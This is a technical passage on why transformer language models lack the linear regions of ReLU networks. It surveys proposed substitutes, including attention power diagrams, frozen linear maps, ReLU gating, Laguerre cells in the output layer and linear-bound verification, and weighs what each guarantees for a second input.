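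Two inputs that use the same experts throughout the model share more of their computation than two inputs that don't. But each expert is a SwiGLU network, so the model still doesn't apply one affine function to both.

Routing also makes it harder to treat neighbouring pieces as nearly the same. A ReLU network's output is continuous at a boundary, but with routing the output can jump. For example, if a router picks one of two experts whose outputs near the boundary are 1 and 5, the output jumps by 4 when the second expert's score overtakes the first's, however small the change in the input. An error bound based on distance from the boundary would not account for this jump.

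DeepSeek-V4 has another switch inside its gated units. To keep training stable, its developers capped the gate at 10 and limited the factor it multiplies to values between −10 and 10. When the gate is at its cap and the other factor is within its limits, the unit's output is a constant times an affine function, so it is exactly affine in that layer's inputs. This is unlikely to happen in many units at once, because the limits are meant for outliers.

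### A hard maximum gives curved boundaries

An engineer could try to restore linear regions by replacing every smooth part of the transformer. Attention would copy the value with the highest score instead of averaging all the values, and the model would use ungated ReLU layers and no normalisation. Two inputs with the same highest-scoring positions and the same activation pattern would then share an affine function. However, the set of inputs with the same highest-scoring positions would generally not be convex.

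Consider a query q and two tokens x₁ and x₂, all single numbers, with each token serving as its own key. The scores are qx₁ and qx₂, so token 1 wins when

q(x₁ − x₂) > 0.

Unlike the conditions for a ReLU region, this one multiplies two parts of the input:

| Input (q, x₁, x₂) | q(x₁ − x₂) | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 0) | 2 | Token 1 |
| (−2, 0, 1) | 2 | Token 1 |
| Midpoint, (−0.5, 1, 0.5) | −0.25 | Token 2 |

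Token 1 ranks first at both ends of the line but not in the middle, so a result for the two ends doesn't extend to the points between them. The tester also can't use a linear program over the whole set, because the condition isn't linear.

In this small example, the product is positive when both factors are positive or both are negative, so the tester can split the set into two convex pieces and run a linear program on each. This no longer works when queries and keys have two or more numbers. If the query is (a, 1) and subtracting token 2's key from token 1's gives (b, −1), token 1 wins when ab > 1, and the boundary is a hyperbola. Token 2 wins when (a, b) is (0.25, 3) or (3, 0.25), but token 1 wins at their midpoint, (1.625, 1.625). No finite number of flat cuts can reproduce this boundary. Minimizing a linear expression under conditions of this kind is NP-hard in general, whereas a linear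 program can be solved in polynomial time.

The boundaries would be flat if the keys were fixed and only the query varied, as in the case Su and Liu analyse. In a real transformer, changing a token normally changes its query, key and value together.

Hard selection also makes the attention output discontinuous. In the example with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, the output is 2 when q is slightly above zero and 0 when q is slightly below.

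Some current models already combine hard selection with softmax. To handle texts of up to a million tokens, DeepSeek-V4 compresses the keys and values of earlier tokens into a smaller number of entries. In about half of its layers, each position then uses only the entries with the highest scores, up to 1,024 of them in the larger version of the model, along with the most recent tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the score of an entry as

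w₁ · max(0, q₁ · K) + w₂ · max(0, q₂ · K) + … ,

where the weights w, the queries q and the entry's key K all depend on the input. Even if each of these were an affine function of the input, the score would contain products of three of them. The boundary between choosing one entry and choosing another is therefore curved, although the formula contains ReLUs. After the selection, the model applies ordinary softmax attention to the chosen entries, so the function is curved on both sides of the boundary as well.

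The newer model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) keeps expert routing and a similar selection step. Some of its layers reuse an earlier layer's selection, so there are fewer separate choices, but the boundaries between those choices are still curved.

### Texts are isolated points

Even if a transformer had linear regions, it would be difficult to test with them, because each text is a separate point in the embedding space and almost all the points between texts correspond to no text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 1,000 positions, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, possible inputs. DeepSeek-V4 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and accepts up to a million of them, so the number of its possible inputs has about 5.1 million digits.

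A region in embedding space therefore extends a result to a new text only if it contains the embeddings of at least two texts. A proof for a small ball around a prompt's embedding can cover infinitely many points but only one prompt. The smallest edit replaces a whole token, which moves the input from one embedding to another. A 1,000-token prompt has about 50 million single-token variants, and a ball that reaches none of them contains no other text of the same length.

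The straight line between two prompts has the same problem, because the points between them usually don't correspond to any text. For example, the point halfway between the embeddings of "cat" and "dog" is usually not the embedding of any token. In a ReLU network that takes images, by contrast, the points between two images are also images, although a person might not recognise them. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, use such a line to connect a familiar instruction to an unfamiliar one. They extend a score along the line and point out that the texts don't determine the score's values between the ends. A result about the points in between describes the model's formula, but no user can enter those points as text.

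Discreteness matters less for images. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also accepts images, whose pixels can change in small steps, so many other images can be close to any given one. But the part of the model that processes images uses RMSNorm and SwiGLU, which prevent linear regions there too.

Two texts could also undergo exactly the same computation if an early layer mapped both to the same internal values, as folding does in a ReLU network, because everything after that layer would then be identical. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, no two prompts produce the same values at the last token, where the next-token prediction is made. The result holds for a transformer with real-analytic parts that starts from random weights and trains by gradient descent for any finite number of steps. The proof applies Mityagin's theorem to the weights instead of the inputs.

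They also looked for exceptions in trained models. Among 100,000 prompts, which form about 5 billion pairs, no two had the same last-token values in any layer. In one test, they put 10,000 different passages in front of the words "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The predicted next word was always "dog", but the smallest distance between the final values of any two prompts in Llama-3.1-8B was about 6.2, far above the 10⁻⁶ that they would have counted as a match.

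The theorem has exceptions, such as a model with identical embeddings for two tokens. Prompts that differ only in those tokens would produce the same values throughout the model, so a tester could extend every result from one to the other. In an ordinary model, a tester can't expect two different prompts to merge into one computation partway through, because their internal values differ. The prompts can still produce the same behavior, as the "dog" example shows.

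## What can stand in for linear regions in a transformer

A transformer can predict the same next word for two prompts even though it has no linear region that could contain them both. Researchers have proposed looser ways to group a transformer's inputs or simplify its computation. A tester using one of these substitutes needs to know what a result for one input guarantees about another, and how large the error can be. Some substitutes describe the computation on a single input almost perfectly but guarantee nothing about any other input.

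### Queries that favour the same key

When the query and the keys in an attention step both vary, the boundaries between inputs that give different positions the highest score are curved. Su and Liu therefore hold the keys fixed and vary only the query q. Key k₁ then scores higher than key k₂ whenever q · (k₁ − k₂) > 0. This condition is linear in q, so the queries for which a given key scores highest form a convex cell with flat sides.

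Together, the cells form a power diagram. A power diagram divides a space among a list of points called sites, each of which has a weight. Every location belongs to the site for which the squared distance minus the weight is smallest. In this case the sites are the keys, and the weight of a key k is its squared length, |k|². For a query q, the quantity to compare is

|q − k|² − |k|² = |q|² − 2q · k.

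The term |q|² is the same for all keys, so the key with the smallest value has the highest score. If all keys have the same length, the key nearest the query wins. If their lengths differ, some keys may never win. For example, if the keys are the numbers −1, 1 and 2, then 2 wins for every positive query and −1 for every negative one, so 1 never wins.

Softmax gives the winning key the largest weight but also gives some weight to the others. With two keys, the loser's weight depends only on the gap between their scaled scores:

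| Score gap | Weight of the losing key |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 0.67% |
| 10 | 0.005% |

If the two positions have the values 1 and 0, this weight is also the error from treating softmax as a hard choice. Su and Liu prove a general version for N keys. If the winner leads every rival by at least δ, the attention output differs from the winner's value by at most

D(N − 1)e^(−δ),

where D is the largest distance between the winner's value and any other value. The error therefore shrinks exponentially as the query moves away from the boundaries.

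They also compare two queries directly. If the same key leads by at least δ for both q and q′, the two attention outputs differ by at most

2DK(N − 1)e^(−δ) · |q′ − q|,

where K is the largest distance between the winning key and any other key, with the usual scaling included in the keys. With two keys, D = K = 1 and a lead of 5, outputs for queries at a distance of 1 differ by at most about 0.013. This is a guarantee of the kind a tester needs, although it covers only one attention head.

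The lead must be larger when there are more keys. If 999 keys each score 5 below the top key, together they get 87% of the attention weight. A lead of about 11.9 would bring the bound back to 0.67% of D.

A more serious limit is that the keys and values must stay the same. If two prompts differ only in their last token, the keys and values at all earlier positions are the same in every layer, because language models exclude later positions from attention. But the last token also attends to itself, and its own key and value change, so the tester has to bound that change separately. If the prompts differ earlier, the theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

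### Counting the hard-routing regions

Su and Liu also count the regions of a simplified transformer. One head with N keys has at most N cells. With H heads, each combination of winners can form a region, which gives at most Nᴴ. The dimension d of the model's internal vectors sets another limit. Multiplying a vector by a positive number doesn't change any winner, so only its direction matters, and directions vary in d − 1 dimensions. With L layers, the largest possible number of regions grows in proportion to

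N^(L · min(H, d − 1)).

For example, with 512 keys and d = 512, one head in one layer has at most 512 cells, and eight heads allow up to 512⁸ (about 5 · 10²¹) combinations of cells. A trained model may have far fewer.

The formula gives the growth rate as N increases while H, L, d and the width of the feed-forward layers stay fixed. It requires fixed keys, hard attention in place of softmax, ReLU feed-forward layers and no normalisation. It uses an artificial form of attention, because hard attention with ordinary fixed values would output a constant in each cell. The upper bound also assumes that no region collapses onto a boundary of the next layer.

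Su and Liu state that the count applies to this hard-routing skeleton, not to the softmax model. The skeleton has the same winning keys as softmax for any given query, but the softmax output is still curved.

### Linear maps frozen at one input

The next approach keeps the whole model but simplifies its computation for one text. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, runs a model on a text and then treats three kinds of numbers as constants: the attention weights, the divisors used for normalisation, and the outputs of the gates in the feed-forward layers. In models without bias terms, everything that remains is linear. The final internal vector y is then a sum of matrices multiplied by the token embeddings,

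y = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + J_Tx_T.

The frozen map reproduces the vector from which the model predicts the next token, with a relative error of about one in a million in 32-bit arithmetic and one in a thousand in 16-bit arithmetic. Golden demonstrates the method on six families of models, including a compressed version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

A single SiLU neuron shows why this accuracy doesn't extend to other inputs. SiLU(z) is z multiplied by s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At z = 1, s is 0.731, so the frozen map is 0.731z. The table compares it with the tangent, the straight line that has the same value and slope as SiLU at 1:

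| z | SiLU(z) | Map frozen at 1 | Tangent at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 1.1 | 0.825 | 0.804 | 0.824 |
| 2 | 1.762 | 1.462 | 1.659 |

The frozen map has the wrong slope even at z = 1, where its value is exact. SiLU's slope there is 0.93, but the map's is 0.73. A tester who wants to know how small changes affect the output should therefore use the ordinary Jacobian, which gives the tangent.

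In a ReLU network, the frozen numbers would be the zeros and ones of the activation pattern, which stay the same throughout a region. In a transformer, the frozen numbers normally change with every input. It is also easy to find a linear map that matches almost any function exactly at one input, as 3x matches x² at x = 3. Golden points out that the transformer's map must be recomputed for each text and can be very different for nearby inputs.

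In one experiment, Golden took the map for "The Golden Gate" from a middle layer of Qwen 3 8B, applied it to the prompt "Here is a painting of the", and mixed the result with the layer's normal output. The model continued with the Golden Gate Bridge. Without the intervention, it had continued with "the same scene as in the previous question". The map brought content from the first prompt into the second, which may be useful for steering a model. But testing whether two prompts are computed the same way requires a map that predicts what the model does with the second prompt on its own.

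### Language models with ReLU layers

Some language models use ReLUs in their feed-forward layers. Within one such layer, if it is ungated, two input vectors with the same activation pattern go through the same affine map, exactly as in a ReLU network. This guarantee covers only what the layer does to those vectors and doesn't extend through attention or normalisation.

Most current models have gated layers, for which the guarantee is weaker. With a ReLU as the gate, the layer computes

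W₂[max(0, W₁x) ⊙ W₃x],

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. If the pattern of the gates is fixed, the output is a quadratic function of x, because each active neuron multiplies two linear functions.

A tester can still make use of this. Suppose two inputs to the layer have the same gate pattern, and the layer's outputs are P for the first, Q for the second and M for their midpoint. A fraction t of the way from the first input to the second, the output is exactly

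(1 − t)P + tQ + 4t(1 − t)[M − (P + Q)/2].

The earlier gated unit, which outputs x₁x₂, gives 3 at both (1, 3) and (3, 1) and 4 at their midpoint. A quarter of the way along, at (1.5, 2.5), the formula gives 3.75, which matches 1.5 × 2.5. Three runs of the layer therefore determine its output at every point on the line.

#### What it costs to use ReLUs

In 2023, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, in *ReLU Strikes Back*, replaced the smooth functions in two existing models with ReLUs and trained the models further, on 30 billion tokens. In a second version, which they trained on 50 billion tokens, they also added ReLUs after the normalisation steps. The table shows average accuracy on nine tasks:

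| Model | Original | ReLU in feed-forward layers | More ReLUs after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B (ungated) | 66.8% | 65.2% | 64.8% |
| Llama 7B (gated) | 68.4% | 67.1% | 66.4% |

The first change lowered Falcon's score by 1.6 percentage points and Llama's by 1.3. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that more training would narrow the gap. When they trained an ungated model with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, ReLU, SiLU and GELU gave similar results.

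Later results for gated models were less favourable to ReLU. Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (*Stochastic activations*, 2025) trained models with 3 billion parameters and measured their loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the correct next token. The loss was 1.974 with SiLU and 2.043 with ReLU, so the ReLU model gave the correct token about 7% less probability on geometric average. They closed most of this gap by choosing at random between SiLU and ReLU for negative sums during training, then switching to ReLU for the last 5% of the steps, which produced a ReLU-only model with a loss of 1.992.

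Engineers are mainly interested in ReLUs because a neuron that outputs zero saves computation. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) combined ReLU gates with a penalty on large activations. They report that more than 99% of the activations became zero with a negligible effect on performance, and that their software then ran models with billions of parameters up to 20.5% faster. They acknowledge that SiLU has small but consistent advantages.

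ReLU remains uncommon in transformers. *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* (2026) describes SiLU-gated layers as standard and warns that training with ReLU from scratch can leave some neurons permanently off. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) lists newer variants that restore ReLU's zeros, but these aren't piecewise linear, because squared ReLU outputs z² when it is on and dReLU multiplies two ReLUs together.

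Even when most neurons are off, two inputs are unlikely to have exactly the same activation pattern. If 100 neurons in a layer of 10,000 are on, there are more than 10²⁴¹ possible patterns. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that ReLU models reuse many of the same neurons from one token to the next, but the exact guarantee requires the whole pattern to match.

### Soft patterns for smooth neurons

A smooth neuron can have a probability of being on instead of a definite on/off state. Lomeli and colleagues describe a random neuron that passes its sum z through unchanged with probability s(z), where s is the sigmoid function, and otherwise outputs zero. This neuron is on with probability 99.3% when z is 5 and 50% when z is 0. Its average output is z · s(z), which is SiLU(z), so an ungated SiLU layer computes the average output of a layer of these random neurons over all possible on/off patterns.

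This gives the tester a bound for two inputs to the same layer. Replacing SiLU with ReLU changes a neuron's output by exactly

|z| / (1 + e^|z|).

The error is 0.24 at z = ±2, 0.033 at z = ±5, and 0.0005 at z = ±10. If every neuron's sum has the same sign for both inputs and is at least 5 away from zero, the layer applies the same affine function to both, with an error of at most about 0.033 times the total size of the weights leading to each output. For 10,000 neurons with weights of size 0.01, this bound is about 3.3. If every sum is at least 10 away from zero, the bound falls to about 0.05.

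Such errors can be large in a whole model. Lomeli and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model that applied either SiLU or ReLU to negative sums, at random with equal probability, and always applied ReLU to positive ones. Its loss was 1.999 when they tested it with the same random mixture and 2.889 with ReLU alone. That increase corresponds to about 59% less probability for the correct token. The loss rose this much even though SiLU and ReLU never differ by more than 0.28 on a single neuron and the model was trained with both.

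### Laguerre cells and the predicted token

The last step of most language models is exactly affine. It takes the dot product of the final internal vector h with a weight vector W_j for each token j in the vocabulary, and may add a constant b_j. The token with the largest result is the model's top prediction. The vectors h that lead to the same top token therefore form a convex cell, whatever functions the earlier layers use.

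Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, describe these cells as a Laguerre–Voronoi diagram, also called a power diagram. Token j has site W_j/2 and weight b_j + |W_j|²/4. They treat each cell as a concept, such as "dog", and a union of cells as a category, such as "pet".

Two texts whose final vectors lie in the same cell have the same top token, and so does every weighted average of those vectors. If token i scores higher than token j, it stays ahead as long as the final vector h moves by less than the difference between their scores divided by |W_i − W_j|, where W_i and W_j are the two tokens' weight lists. For example, if the scores differ by 4 and |W_i − W_j| is 2, h can move by any distance less than 2.

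However, the tester has to run the model on a new text to find its h, and that run already gives the top token. The cell doesn't show how the model arrived at h. It doesn't fix the probabilities either, so the same token could have a probability of 30% for one text and 99% for another. If the model samples its next token from these probabilities, the two texts can lead to very different behaviour.

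Ma and Wolfinger extend the idea to earlier layers by letting each position attend only to itself, which reduces attention to a linear map. If the feed-forward layers are also piecewise linear, the rest of the model has linear regions, according to a theorem whose formula includes no normalisation. For models with smooth functions, they propose replacing each function with a small ReLU network, keeping the total error below ε on a chosen dataset. This error bound does not cover texts outside the dataset.

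The same simplification can be used to read what a model represents partway through its computation. In one test, the prompts described a fictional world in which two cities had swapped names, then asked about a landmark in a third city. Gemma-2-9B gave the correct city at most 3% of the time. Reading layer 20 with the new method recovered the correct city in 41% of the prompts about Paris, 50% about Berlin and 6% about London. The method can recover information that the final answer leaves out, but a successful reading of one text doesn't predict a successful reading of another.

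### Proving bounds without a shared function

A verifier can bound each curved part of the model between two linear functions that hold for every input in a set, much as it does for ReLUs. If the bounds are close enough together, they prove the property being checked for the whole set, even if the inputs don't share a linear function.

In one example, an attention head has two positions, and a single number x between 0 and 1 describes the input. The first position's score is higher than the second's by 2 + 2x. The first position's value is v = 1.2 − 0.2x and the second's is 0, so the head outputs wv, where w is the weight of the first position. The tester has run the head at x = 0, where it outputs 1.057, and wants to prove that the output stays above 0.9 for every x.

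The simplest bound multiplies the lowest possible weight, 0.881, by the lowest possible value, 1. The result is 0.881, which is too low. But the weight is lowest at x = 0 and the value is lowest at x = 1, so the verifier can do better by keeping x in the formulas:

1. Over this range, the graph of the softmax weight never falls below the line joining its two ends, so w ≥ 0.881 + 0.101x.
2. Since w is at least 0.881 and v is at least 1, the product (w − 0.881)(v − 1) cannot be negative. Multiplying it out gives wv ≥ 0.881v + w − 0.881.
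3. Substituting the formulas for v and w gives wv ≥ 1.057 − 0.075x, which is at least 0.982.

This proves the property for every x from 0 to 1, although the head computes a curved function and no two of these inputs have the same attention weights.

The same method works for SiLU and GELU, but the bounds become looser as the range grows. When z lies between 1 and 2, the chord and tangent that enclose SiLU are about 0.025 apart. When z lies between −2 and 2, they are 0.76 apart, about 30 times as far for a range four times as wide. Transformers are harder to bound because they also repeatedly multiply quantities that both depend on the input. Each product needs its own bounds, and the errors then pass through many layers.

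Bounds are most useful when a set contains too many texts to run individually. If ten words in a prompt each have five replacements, the prompt has 6¹⁰ versions, about 60 million. A proof for a set containing all their embeddings would cover every version. But the set would also contain many points that correspond to no text, and a failure at one of them could prevent the proof even if every real version passed.

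None of the works discussed here proves a property of a complete language model in this way. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, show that finding a rule is much easier than proving one. Their tool looks for conditions on a few neurons that predict the output, then passes them to the verifier Marabou. For a small network that classifies MNIST digits, Marabou took 15 seconds to prove a rule for the digit 5, within limits taken from the training images. The proof was fairly easy because the rule concerns the ten neurons of the last layer. It requires the value for 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and the values for eight of the nine other digits to stay below 1,800. For a rule about the 32 neurons in the previous layer, Marabou ruled out six of the nine other digits and ran out of time on the remaining three.

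Gopinath and colleagues also looked for rules in CLIP ViT-L/14, a transformer that matches images with captions. They used 263,168 internal values per image to predict whether the model would correctly tell a car from a truck, and tested the resulting rules but did not prove them. One rule for correct answers has six conditions and made no mistakes on the training images. On new images, 67.0% of the answers it marked as correct were correct. The reported figures imply that the model was right on 100 of the 149 test images, or 67.1%, so the rule was no more accurate than marking every answer as correct.

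### Comparing the substitutes

| Substitute | What is held fixed | Guarantee for a second input | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing cell, Su and Liu | All keys and values, and the winning key with its minimum lead | Output of one attention head, within a proved error | None; theory only |
| Frozen linear map, Golden | Attention weights, normalisation divisors and gates for one text | None without a bound on how these numbers change | Llama 3.3 70B |
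| ReLU pattern, ungated layer | Which neurons are on | The same affine function of that layer's input | Falcon 7B |
| ReLU pattern, gated layer | Which gates are on | The same quadratic function of that layer's input | Llama 7B |
| Soft pattern, ungated SiLU layer | The sign of each neuron's sum and its minimum distance from zero | The same affine function of that layer's input, within a calculable error | None; derived for one layer |
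| Laguerre cell in the last layer, Ma and Wolfinger | The top token | The same top token, but not the same probabilities | Gemma-2-9B |
| Linear bounds on curved functions | The set of allowed inputs | The proved property, for every input in the set | None; worked example with one attention head |
| Rule on internal values, Gopinath and colleagues | Limits on a few values | None unless a verifier proves the rule | CLIP ViT-L/14, tested but not proved |
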